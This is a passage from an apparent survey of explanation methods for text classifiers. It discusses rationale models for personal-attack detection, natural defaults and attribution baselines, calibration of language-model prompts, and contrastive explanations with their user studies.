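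It would be better to test whether the model leaves the right comments unhighlighted. The students' marks from the 2018 experiment could show how often people marked an attack in comments where the model highlights nothing, and how often the model highlights something in comments that people left blank.

### Predicting first and checking what remains

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the two steps, in a procedure they call predict-select-verify. The predictor classifies the full text, the selector picks some words, and the predictor then has to give the same label for those words alone. The selector can't influence the output, because the predictor has already produced it. Reading the full text also avoids a loss of accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg report that on IMDB the 2016 design made 22% more errors than a comparable full-text model, though the attack detector had no such loss.

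For a harmless comment, the verification step is too easy to pass. With a default of 0.05, an empty highlight always passes, and so does "the edit" or almost any other phrase without an insult. Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the highlight contains all the evidence the model used, so "Thanks" might still have determined the output.

They also propose a more informative, contrastive version. The user picks another label as the foil and highlights the words that seem to support it. If the predictor doesn't output the foil for those words alone, the user learns that the model doesn't treat them as support for it. If it does, a search finds the shortest addition that restores the original label. For "He called me a moron, and I'd like an apology", the user would pick "attack" and highlight "moron". The predictor might well label that word alone an attack, and the search might then add "He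 called me". This would show why "moron" didn't get the whole sentence labeled an attack, but the user has to supply both the foil and the words that seem to support it.

Zheng and colleagues object that this procedure runs the model on fragments unlike normal text, so its answers may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce the risk by including randomly masked texts in the predictor's training. Jethani and colleagues take a related approach in REAL-X, for models that select part of the input before predicting. They train the predictor only on random selections, so it can't learn a code from the selector.

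By preventing the empty rationale from encoding the label, REAL-X would bring back the highlights that an attack detector's low default was meant to remove. A random mask reveals nothing about a comment, so the ideal output for an empty mask is the base rate, 11.7%. An empty rationale for a harmless comment would then have a squared error of 0.0137, more than four times the 0.0030 penalty that the 2018 objective sets for one highlighted word in mid-text. Under that objective, the selector could again lower its loss by highlighting "Thanks". REAL-X doesn't stop all encoding either. In an artificial task with ten features, Oosterhuis and colleagues found that it predicted more accurately than any selector could without leaking information.

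The other remedy is to examine the unselected words. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) states the usual requirement that the words outside the rationale shouldn't be enough to infer the correct label. This can catch some bad rationales. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a 2016-style selector that had to keep its selections short tended to pick colour words such as "yellow" from reviews of a beer's appearance. The rest of the review would still show whether the writer liked how the beer looked.

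An empty rationale can't meet this requirement, because the unselected words are the whole comment, and anyone can tell that a friendly comment is harmless. The second predictor in the 2018 experiment avoids this problem because it has its own default. When the rationale is empty, it in effect checks again whether the comment contains an attack. But both predictors learn from the same labels, so they may miss the same veiled insult.

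The check also doesn't prevent private codes. Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector could highlight all the relevant words and still add a signal, which the predictor then uses instead of the words. Puli and colleagues prove that a search for leftover information can miss encoding. In their example, one feature determines which of two others the label depends on. If the selector always reveals the correct one, it leaves nothing predictive behind, but it hides the feature that determined which one to reveal. Likewise, a second predictor could correctly find no attack in "He called me a moron, and I'd like an apology" without showing the reader which words made "moron" harmless.

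## Which tasks have a natural default and which do not

An attack detector can output "harmless" for an empty rationale because a comment without an attack is harmless. Many tasks have no such outcome. Carton and colleagues write that a default value makes sense for personal attacks but not for the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used. Their reasoning suggests three conditions for a natural default.

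1. The outcome holds unless something specific is present in the input.
2. People would assume it from a blank input.
3. It needs no evidence of its own.

An outcome can meet one condition and fail another. A bank would turn down a blank loan application, so "refuse" meets the second condition, but it fails the third because an applicant who fills in the form and is refused can reasonably expect reasons.

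A "blank" comment could be an empty one or one that nobody has read. An empty comment contains no attack, so it is certainly harmless. An unread comment might contain one, and the best estimate of that probability is the base rate, about 12% in the Wikipedia data. The second condition is about the empty comment, which an empty rationale resembles because the selector has processed the whole comment and selected nothing to pass on.

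### Applying the test

Detecting personal attacks meets all three conditions, although the "something specific" isn't always a word that a model can highlight. One comment in the 2018 paper reads "an anarchist who supports intellectual property. amazing." Its target was 0.3, so some annotators saw an attack in the sarcasm, but the model's output was 0.057. The model gave exactly the same output for an unrelated comment about editing a talk page, so 0.057 was probably its default, which would mean that it highlighted nothing in either comment.

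Predicting beer ratings from reviews has no natural default. A reviewer who rates a beer's appearance low has usually seen something wrong with it, and one who rates it high has seen something good. Neither rating is correct merely because the review lacks some particular phrase. An empty review doesn't make any rating correct either, although a reader who hasn't seen a review might guess the average.

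A middle rating looks like a better candidate, but a reviewer may give one either because they had nothing to say about the beer's looks or because they liked the colour and disliked the foam. An empty rationale suits the first case, but in the second it leaves out both the praise and the complaint.

Whether a task has a natural default depends on the question as well as the text. If the task were to decide whether the same beer reviews mention a fault, "no fault" would be a natural default.

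Classifying reviews as positive or negative has no natural default, for the same reason that rating them has none. Adding a "neutral" label helps only partly, because some neutral reviews contain no opinions while others contain opinions that cancel out.

In fact-checking, a model reads a claim and a document and decides whether the document supports or refutes the claim. With only those two labels, the task has no natural default, because each label needs a passage to back it up. A third label, "not enough information", would provide one. It is correct unless some passage supports or refutes the claim, so it is the obvious answer when the document is blank.

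A model can still have a default on the two-label version. Carton, Rathore and Tan suggest that their model may have tended to predict "supports" unless it detected evidence against the claim. Such a tendency would come from training and wouldn't make "supports" a natural default, because a blank document doesn't support any claim.

Inference between sentences is harder to judge. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither, which is called "neutral". Neutral seems to meet the first condition, because it applies unless the first sentence entails or contradicts the second. But it can have evidence of its own. Suppose the first sentence is "A man sits on a couch with a pencil" and the second is "A man is writing to his sister". To explain why the pair is neutral, someone could point to "to his sister", which the first sentence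 neither supports nor rules out. In fact-checking, a person could also mark the unsupported part of the claim, so "not enough information" is clearly a natural default only if the rationale must come from the document.

### What people mark

If an outcome needs no evidence, people asked to mark the evidence for it should mark little or nothing. Carton, Rathore and Tan measured the share of words included in human rationales in six datasets, and found large differences between labels in two of them.

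| Task | Candidate default | Result of the test | Share of words marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | No attack | Passes | Under 5% for no attack, 35% for attacks |
| Inference between sentences | Neutral | Unclear | 16% for neutral, about 40% for entailment |
| Fact-checking, two labels | None | Fails | Similar for both labels, 24% overall |
| Sentiment, short film review excerpts | None | Fails | Similar for both labels, 35% overall |
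| Sentiment, full film reviews | None | Fails | Similar for both labels, 11% overall |

The figures fit the test well, including the intermediate case. Carton, Rathore and Tan describe neutral pairs as another example of evidence through absence, but 16% is far from zero, so people evidently found something to mark.

Some of this agreement comes from how the researchers collected the rationales. The students marked few words in harmless comments because their task was to highlight attacks. For the short film review excerpts, Carton, Rathore and Tan used an algorithm to derive rationales from annotators' sentiment ratings of every phrase. The algorithm treats strong praise and strong criticism alike.

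The sixth dataset shows that a task can have a natural default even when its labels are equally common. It contains proposed answers to questions about a text, each labelled true or false. An answer is arguably false unless the text supports it, which would make "false" a default. But the rationales for true and false answers have to be about the same length, because each consists of the two to four sentences needed to answer the question.

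### Four places to start from

When a task has no natural default, the designer still has to choose a starting point for the explanation. The obvious candidates are the default implied by the labels, the base rate, the decision boundary, and what the user expected. Suppose an attack detector outputs a probability of 0.30, which is −0.85 in log-odds. The evidence to explain is the difference between −0.85 and the starting point's log-odds.

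| Starting point | Probability | Evidence in log-odds | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default suggested by the labels | 0.05 | +2.10 | Why isn't this clearly harmless? |
| Base rate (illustrative) | 0.12 | +1.15 | Why is this riskier than the average comment? |
| Decision boundary | 0.50 | −0.85 | Why didn't the model flag this? |
| User's expectation | 0.90 | −3.04 | Why is this so much lower than I expected? |

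Every row has the same comment, model and output, but the sign changes with the default. If the default is 0.05 or 0.12, the explanation points to evidence of an attack in the comment, whereas with a default of 0.5 or 0.9 it has to show why the score isn't higher.

A rationale from a model with a default of 0.05 can supply only the first figure, the +2.10 that the highlighted words add to the log-odds whatever starting point the reader has in mind. For a reader who expected 0.9, the total difference of −3.04 is the sum of that +2.10 and −5.14, the gap between 0.9 and the model's default, which no highlighted word explains. The reader wants to know why the score is low but sees only the words that raised it. To make the words account for the whole difference, the designer would have to train the model with a different default.

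### The average prediction

The base rate is the starting point in SHAP, a widely used method that gives each feature of an input a share of the credit for the model's output. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's share is the average change in the output when that feature joins the ones already present, taken over every order in which the features could join. Before any feature has joined, the output is the average prediction, which SHAP users call the base value. The shares therefore add up as follows:

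output = base value + sum of the features' shares

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes several methods called Shapley values. Some start from an average over many inputs, and others start from the model's output for one chosen input, called the baseline. Even methods that start from the same average can divide the credit among features differently. For a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten features, one method still gave those seven some credit, because it averaged over patients with matching values and so picked up correlations in the data.

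The same diabetes model is linear, with an intercept, or bias, of 154.15, which is close to the average outcome in the data. In a simple model with features centred on zero, the bias and the base value are nearly equal. The attack detector's default of 0.05, by contrast, is well below the average of 0.117.

An average also depends on whether it is taken over probabilities or log-odds. Suppose a detector scores ten comments, giving nine of them 0.02 and the other 0.92. The average probability is 0.11. The average log-odds is −3.26, which corresponds to a probability of 0.037. Either could be the base value, and a comment that scores 0.06 is below the first and above the second.

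The choice of comments used to set the default matters too. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an older man's predicted risk of death, which one can compare with the risk among older men as well as in the whole population. For comments, Wulczyn and colleagues found rates of personal attacks from 0.9% in a random sample to 16.9% around the time of a block. In log-odds, an output of 0.10 is evidence of +2.50 relative to the first rate and −0.60 relative to the second.

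For tasks such as beer ratings, the average prediction can serve as the default. It always exists, and it makes sense to a reader who wants to know why this beer did better or worse than others. For an attack detector, though, using the average would mean that a score of 0.05 needs explaining again, which the low default was meant to avoid.

### The decision boundary

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, argue that explanations should start where the user's decision changes. They call a value neutral if a person's choice depends on whether the prediction falls above or below it. A prediction exactly at that value favors neither option. They conclude that this is the natural meaning of missing information, at least for someone who has to act on the output. A baseline of zeros or averages is set without regard to how people use the model, so the model's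 output for it may be unrelated to any decision.

Many inputs can produce the neutral value, so Izzo and colleagues add a fairness rule for choosing among them. In a model of credit risk, for example, debt raises the risk and income lowers it. The procedure starts with the lowest debt and the highest income in the data, then moves both features through their percentiles at the same pace. When debt reaches its 30th percentile, income is at its 70th. The output rises smoothly from its lowest possible value to its highest, so it must pass through the neutral value, and the input at that point is the baseline. This proof covers networks with a single layer and continuous features. For deeper networks, they apply the procedure backwards through the layers, which requires an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

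They tested the baseline on artificial data and on a dataset of credit card customers, some of whom had defaulted. As they replaced more features with baseline values, only the neutral baseline brought the model's log-odds steadily towards zero on both datasets. That end point was expected, since they had chosen the baseline so that the model would score it 0.5. When they tested whether the method found the most important features, averaging over the data did best on the artificial data, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit card data.

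For text, a designer could set the default output directly to the decision boundary instead of searching for an input that produces it. With a boundary of 0.5, this would restore the starting default of the original 2016 design, and with it the incentive to highlight "Thanks" in harmless comments. Izzo and colleagues criticise the zero baseline because, when features only record whether something is present, it never gives an absent feature any credit. That is a fault if the lack of a steady job matters to a loan decision, but it is useful in an attack detector, where an explanation doesn't need to list the insults missing from a comment.

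The decision boundary suits a person who wants to contest a decision, provided that the explanation uses the system's actual threshold. Wulczyn and colleagues flagged comments that scored above 0.425. In log-odds, a comment that scores 0.46 is 0.14 above that threshold but 0.16 below a score of 0.5. An explanation that started from 0.5 would therefore list reasons not to flag a comment that the system had flagged.

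Sentiment is a better fit, since neither label is a default and 0.5 is midway between them. Ratings have no boundary unless someone uses them to make a decision, for example if a shop stocked only beers with a predicted rating of at least 4 out of 5. Izzo and colleagues left predicting quantities to future work.

### What the user expected

Starting from the user's expectation makes sense when a score is surprising. A moderator who opens a comment that five users have reported may well expect a score near 0.9. But the model doesn't have access to this number, and the next moderator may expect something else. Besch and Gerstenberg's experiment showed that what people expected beforehand is also a poor guide to the alternative they have in mind once they know the outcome. An interface could ask each user for a guess before showing the score, but a default built in during training can't vary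 between users.

### Inputs that stand for "no information"

Most methods that score each feature start from a baseline input rather than an output that the designer sets. Integrated Gradients, for example, moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps and adds up each feature's effect along the way. The ideal baseline would contain no information but still be something the model can process normally. Chen and colleagues warn that such an input may not exist.

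Zero is a common default, but its meaning depends on how the data was coded. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a linear model uses height, weight and gender. A man's gender gets a share of zero if 0 stands for male, but a share of −10 in an equivalent model where 0 stands for female. Using averages as the default avoids this dependence on coding, but the average person in the data is half female and half male.

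Weather and climate models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests several methods on the Lorenz system, three equations that serve as a toy model of chaotic weather. An explanation that uses an all-zero input as its baseline describes departures from a state the system never reaches. The system may never reach its mean state either. The paper suggests that, depending on the aim, the baseline could instead be the usual conditions for that day of the year, a reference forecast, or another run of the same forecast. Each of these makes the comparison specific, much as asking why Johnson won rather than another named runner does.

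Replacing part of an input can also add information. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* that black or grey patches in a photograph can form new edges that an image model may respond to. They broke down a model's output into the effects of combinations of inputs, such as a bird's forehead, eyes and beak appearing together. They then measured how much of these effects remained after masking and how many new ones appeared, with lower scores being better.

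| Baseline | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Baseline learned for the model | 0.22 | 0.12 |

No simple baseline was best on both datasets. The learned baseline was, although Ren and colleagues designed it to do well by this criterion.

Researchers disagree even about whether a black image is a good default. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* calls zero, which is black, a natural reference for image classification because dark pixels are often uninformative background. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score features, says zero is almost always wrong for images and recommends a blurred or average image. Ren and colleagues' results support that advice for the digits but contradict it for the photographs.

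The choice also affects which method appears to work best. Researchers often test an explanation by replacing the pixels it ranks highest and watching the output change. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, argue that any replacement will favour some methods over others. They look for one that removes information without making the image too unlike real ones, and find that existing baselines that do better on one aim do worse on the other.

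Like the 2018 paper, *FRInGe* (2026) defines "no information" through the model's output, but it uses a different value. Its reference is the most uncertain output, in which every label has the same probability (0.5 each for two labels, a third each for three). This is a sensible way to represent knowing nothing about an input, whereas a default of 0.05 represents having checked for an attack and found none.

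Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the one true explanation. They cite work in which switching Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline to a mean baseline changed the sign of most features' contributions for the same model and input. Their ten-item reporting checklist covers which baseline the researcher used or, if the researcher averaged over many baselines, where they came from and how many there were. It also covers whether the explained output is a probability or a log-odds. For a rationale model, the corresponding information would be the trained model's output on a fully masked text.

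### Blank prompts for language models

Language models can classify text without further training. The user writes a prompt containing a few labelled examples and a new text, then compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible label words. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3's results depended heavily on the prompt. Reordering four labelled film reviews could move the accuracy of one version of the model from 54% to 93%. The model tended to repeat labels that were frequent in the prompt or close to its end, and it favoured words that were common in its training data.

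To measure this bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the new text with "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. They then divided each label's probability by its probability for "N/A", which makes the corrected result for "N/A" exactly even. With two labels, this is the same as subtracting a constant from the log-odds:

corrected log-odds = log-odds for the text − log-odds for "N/A"

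Here the constant is 0.48. A review with a 0.58 probability of being positive has log-odds of 0.32. The correction lowers this to −0.16, which changes the prediction from positive to negative. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for "N/A", an empty text and a mask marker. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

The output for "N/A" is a default in the sense that the model gives it when there is nothing to classify. But Carton and colleagues chose their default for its meaning, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured one that nobody had chosen and removed it. Their method assumes that the right answer to a blank input is an even split. That is reasonable for sentiment, which has no natural default, but not for personal attacks. A language model that gave "N/A" a 0.05 probability of being an attack would be right, yet the correction would raise that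 to 0.50 and raise the score of a comment from 0.30 to 0.89. For tasks that pass the test, one could correct the output for a blank input to 0.05 instead.

The correction also shifts every text's log-odds by the same amount, so it can change which texts the model flags but doesn't identify which words led to the flag. The default changes with the prompt, since different examples, or the same ones in a different order, produce a different output for "N/A".

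*RBCorr* (2026), a paper on correcting biased answers to yes-or-no questions, still uses the method as a point of comparison, replacing the question with "N/A". Whether an even split between "yes" and "no" is right depends on the questions, because "no" is a natural default for "Does this comment contain a threat?" but not for "Is Paris larger than Rome?"

"N/A" isn't always free of content either. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tried it on a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" as both the question and the sentence, the model leaned towards "entailment", the label for a sentence that answers the question. They suspect this was because the two texts were identical. A model therefore doesn't necessarily treat a blank pair as neutral, which is a further reason to doubt that "neutral" is a natural default for inference between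 sentences. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the texts themselves, but Zhou and colleagues found that this failed on the same task, possibly because the model picked up accidental connections between the words.

Zhou and colleagues subtract the model's average output over a batch of real texts instead of using blank inputs. SHAP's base value is the same kind of average, and both depend on which texts are averaged. The method also assumes that the labels are reasonably balanced. With two labels, it assigns each text to one or the other according to whether its score is above or below the average. In a batch of entirely harmless comments, it would therefore label at least one an "attack" unless all the scores were identical.

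On balanced data, the batch average corrects label bias much better than a blank input does. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five fairly small language models with 20 pairs of label words. The models often gave nearly every text the same label, such as "circle" when the choices were "circle" and "square". Of 45 such cases, blank inputs restored a reasonable balance between the labels in only 16. Subtracting the batch average restored it in all 45, and restored accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the scores contained no usable information about the texts once the bias was removed.

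Guo and Yuan's results also show that a language model's default can be unstable. With no labelled examples in the prompt, one model gave "safe" an average probability of 0.61 against "unsafe". With four or more examples, half or just over half of them labelled "safe", it answered "unsafe" for every text, in all 51 combinations of example number and order that they tried. Another model, trained for chat, sometimes answered "neutral", which was not one of the two labels on offer.

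## Naming the alternative when no default exists

Beer ratings have no natural default, but someone who asks why a model predicted two stars rather than four has already named an alternative. An explanation can start from that alternative, called the foil, and different users can ask about different foils. Of the four methods below, only the one that extracts a rationale for every label needs specially trained selectors.

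### Keeping what separates two labels

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, work with the list of numbers, h, that a classifier computes from a text just before its last step. The last layer holds a list of weights, w, for each label. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, written w·h, gives the label's total. To explain why the model chose a fact over a foil, they subtract the foil's weights from the fact's:

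u = w(fact) − w(foil)

The log-odds of the fact against the foil are then u·h. Any part of h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both totals, so they discard it and keep only the part that lies along u:

h′ = u × (u·h) / (u·u)

Their example is a biography of a dentist who is affiliated with a medical centre and specialises in oral surgery. Suppose h contains only two numbers, a 2 for how medical the text is and a 1 for how much it concerns teeth. Real networks use hundreds of numbers, few of which have such clear meanings.

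| | Weight on "medical" | Weight on "teeth" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Surgeon | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Accountant | −1 | 0 | −2 |

For "dentist rather than surgeon", u is (0, 2) and h′ is (0, 1), so the medical content is removed. For "dentist rather than accountant", u is (2, 2) and h′ is (1.5, 1.5), so both numbers matter.

Jacovi and colleagues find the words responsible by masking some of them and measuring the drop in the fact's share of the two probabilities, p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil)). That share equals σ(u·h), and discarding the rest of h leaves u·h unchanged. The measurement would therefore be the same without the discarding step, because the contrast comes from the subtraction.

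They applied the method to a model that sorts biographies into 27 professions. About 90% of the paralegals in the data are women. When the model predicted "paralegal", masking names and pronouns lowered that label's share against "attorney" by an average of 10.5 percentage points, but by only 1.2 points against "accountant". The model evidently used gender, or something else that names reveal, to separate two similar legal jobs.

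### Comparing the next word with a rival

A language model chooses each word from tens of thousands of candidates. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continued with "barking". Ordinary explanation methods usually give the highest score to the last word of the prompt, "from". That word helps explain why the next word is a verb ending in "-ing", but not why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking".

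Yin and Neubig's most direct method erases one prompt word at a time. If q is the model's output for a candidate with the full prompt and q₋ᵢ is its output without word i, the word's contrastive score is

[q(chosen) − q₋ᵢ(chosen)] − [q(foil) − q₋ᵢ(foil)]

The first bracket is what the word adds to the chosen candidate, and the second is what it adds to the foil. The figures below are invented.

| Prompt word | Adds to "barking" | Adds to "crying" | Adds to "walking" | Score against "crying" | Score against "walking" |
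|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| dog | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| from | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

"From" adds the most to the score for "barking", but it adds about as much to the rivals' scores, so it explains neither contrast. "Dog" explains why the model didn't choose "crying", and "stop" explains why it didn't choose "walking". Yin and Neubig found the same two words using real scores from GPT-2.

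Erasing takes an extra model run for every word, which is slow for long texts. Two faster versions use the gradient, which estimates how much the difference between the two candidates would change if a word's internal representation changed slightly.

Yin and Neubig checked the scores on sentences where grammar determines the right word. In "Katherine can't help herself", the evidence for "herself" rather than "himself" is "Katherine". They ranked the words in each sentence by score and averaged one divided by the rank of the first evidence word, so a perfect result is 1. With erasure, naming the foil raised this average from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-2 and from 0.64 to 0.71 for GPT-Neo, a similar model. Random scores gave 0.58 and 0.59, so even the higher averages are modest.

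When GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical word, contrastive scores were not clearly better than ordinary ones. This is not necessarily a fault in the contrastive scores, because a model that gets the grammar wrong may not have used the grammatical evidence.

### A rationale for every label

An ordinary rationale model selects one rationale per text, which is awkward for a review that praises a beer's colour and complains about its foam. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains selectors to find evidence for each label, whether or not that label is correct.

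For the label "positive", one selector network takes positive reviews as input and a competing selector takes negative ones. Each is trained to pick a short passage that a third network, the discriminator, will classify as coming from a positive review. Another three networks are trained in the same way for the label "negative".

Suppose "excellent" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, while nearly every review contains a full stop. If the first selector picks full stops, the rival can do the same and the discriminator can't tell their selections apart. If it picks "excellent", the rival can copy it in at most 5% of negative reviews. The first selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in positive reviews, and the rival looks for the same words because it is trained to resemble the first. Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in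 which words occur independently of each other. In that case, private codes such as highlighting a full stop also give no advantage.

On one beer review labeled positive for appearance, the "positive" selector chose "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention", and the "negative" selector chose "really light body like water". The second phrase comes from the part of the review about how the beer feels in the mouth, so although it sounds like a complaint, it isn't evidence about how the beer looks.

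The problem in this example is general, because the selectors are trained to find the best available evidence for whatever label they receive and to highlight close to a preset share of the text. Training therefore favours highlighting something even when a review contains no real evidence for the label. In a test on hotel reviews, when the topic was cleanliness, people who read only the passages chosen for the wrong label guessed that label's sentiment 69% of the time, but many of those passages were about other aspects of the hotel. An attack detector built this way might well highlight parts of a thank-you note as evidence of an attack.

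The method did better on Amazon reviews that contained both pros and cons. For book reviews, 72% of the words it chose for the wrong label matched the reviewer's comments supporting that label, but it found only 20% of those comments.

### Ruling out groups of labels

When a model chooses among a hundred diseases, comparing its prediction with one alternative leaves the other 98 unexplained, and comparing it with all 99 at once is too vague. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues divide the comparison into steps, each of which rules out a group of labels. At each step they apply Good's identity, adding the weight of evidence to the prior log-odds to get the posterior log-odds.

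In their example, a model diagnoses flu. The first step explains why it favoured viral diseases over bacterial ones, and the second why it favoured flu over the other viral diseases. The figures below are invented and describe a model that considers four viral and four bacterial diseases, all equally common.

| | Viral against bacterial | Flu against other viral diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Before any symptoms | 0 | −1.1 |
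| Runny nose | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Sudden high fever | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| Total | +1.5 | +0.9 |

The totals correspond to probabilities of 0.82 that the disease is viral and 0.71 that it is flu if it is viral. Multiplying them gives 0.58, the model's overall probability of flu. A single score for the fever would hide that the fever counts against a viral disease in the first step and in favour of flu in the second.

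When the labels have no natural grouping, an algorithm can choose the groups. It searches for a split that the evidence strongly supports and penalizes splits that are too uneven. If each split halves the labels, eight labels take three steps and a hundred take about seven.

The explanation depends on how the labels are grouped, as Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge. If the first step had separated airway diseases from all others, a runny nose might have been the main evidence, and the viral-bacterial contrast might never have come up. The order in which the calculation adds the symptoms can also change their individual weights.

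Ten practitioners tried the tool on a model that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven accurately answered questions about why the model hadn't predicted certain groups of categories. One said the steps were like a "story of how the prediction was made". These results are encouraging, but they can't show that people did better with the steps, because the study had no comparison group and the questions required that kind of explanation.

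### Whether people highlight different words

If people naturally explain by contrast, the words they highlight in a text should resemble contrastive explanations more than ordinary ones. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, using 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. Some annotators marked the words that explained why the person was, for example, a nurse, while others marked the words that explained why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. Three people annotated each biography in each condition, and a word counted if at least two of them marked it.

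Annotators marked an average of eight words when they had no foil and four when they had one. In a surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" only when they had no foil. But agreement between the two conditions was about as high as agreement among annotators within each condition. Cohen's kappa between conditions ranged from 0.40 to 0.73 across the professions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

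The models' highlights differed even less. Eberle and colleagues computed contrastive and ordinary word scores for three sizes of three language models. On the biographies, the two kinds of score correlated at 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, a model from Google. Both kinds matched the human highlights about equally well, with agreement differing by at most 0.06 in most comparisons. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain by contrast.

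That conclusion is fair, but the agreement figures don't show how much the foil changed. If annotators marked eight words of a 60-word biography without a foil and only four of those eight with one, half the explanation would be gone, yet kappa would still be 0.63, well within the range that Eberle and colleagues report. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, annotators should drop words that fit both professions, such as "medical degree".

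The comparison with models tested whether the foil changed the ranking of the words. It couldn't detect whether the foil made the explanation shorter, because it always took as many of a model's top-scoring words as people had marked.

How much contrastive explanations differ from ordinary ones also depends on the task. In tests on sentiment with two labels, contrastive and ordinary scores had a correlation above 0.99, probably because evidence for "positive" is also evidence against "negative". The scores could differ more with five professions, but a word like "dental" separates a dentist from all four alternatives. Eberle and colleagues suggest that the results could change with hundreds of closely related labels. They also found that the two kinds of explanation differed more when the model was less certain, which is when someone is most likely to ask about the runner-up.

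### Whether a foil helps the reader

Yin and Neubig tested whether explanations helped people predict GPT-2's preferences. Ten graduate students in machine learning read a text and chose which of two possible next words they thought the model preferred. Across 4,000 answers, their accuracy was 61.4% without an explanation. Gradient-based highlights raised it to 64.0% without a foil and 65.6% with one. Erasure-based highlights raised it to 63.1% without a foil and 64.6% with one. Students also said that erasure-based highlights were useful 65% of the time with a foil and 47% without one.

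Naming the foil produced statistically significant gains in accuracy, but of only about 1.5 percentage points. The test also favoured contrastive explanations, because the foil was always the other word available as an answer.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied programs that choose actions using explicit goals, beliefs and preferences. One has the goal of getting coffee and fetches its own staff card to get into the kitchen. A full explanation gives six reasons, including that Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, is out. If the question is why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, the method drops the reasons that apply equally to borrowing, the foil. Only two remain: it had a card, and it preferred using its own.

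Winikoff generated 1,000 random decision trees to see how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Once full explanations had more than ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing, so the difference in length increased with the complexity of the program.

The human results were less consistent. Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people, who saw three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none.

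| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Trust in the pancake robot (median, out of 5) | 3.5 against 3.0 |
| Trust in the drone (median, out of 5) | 3.67 against 3.17 |
| Participants' own rating of their understanding | Higher in one of six situations |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in two of six |
| Perceived quality of the explanation | No significant difference |
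| Preference when shown both | Contrastive in two, full in two, neither in two |

Both differences in trust were statistically significant. But neither group that read explanations differed significantly in trust from the group without explanations, which had median scores of 3.33 and 3.5. Contrastive explanations may therefore have harmed trust less than long ones did, rather than increasing it. In two situations, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation.

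The evidence on understanding is weak. Participants rated their own understanding, and the single significant result had a p-value of 0.04, which is unremarkable among six tests. Winikoff also excluded 57 of the 161 original responses, 27 of them for inconsistent answers about trust.

A contrastive explanation can use the wrong foil, as in one of the situations where people preferred the full explanation. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it in the air. That comparison left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know.

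In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) try to avoid such mismatches by predicting the user's likely mistake and using it as the foil. In their task, people choose the best of seven exercises for imaginary people. One of them, Natalie, is 62, rarely exercises, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommends pilates and adds that many people would choose resistance training, which is better for muscle but worse for flexibility.

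The foil was the exercise, other than the recommended one, that scored highest in a simple model trained on ordinary people's choices. A second model, with weights learned from an expert, scored both exercises on intensity, goals and preferences. Subtracting one set of scores from the other showed where each exercise was better, and a language model turned the differences into prose.

The experiment assigned 628 adults to five groups. They answered five questions without help, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more without help. Their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five, measured what they had learned.

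| Help received | Correct afterwards, without help | Correct while receiving help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | Not applicable |
| Recommendation and ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | Not compared here |
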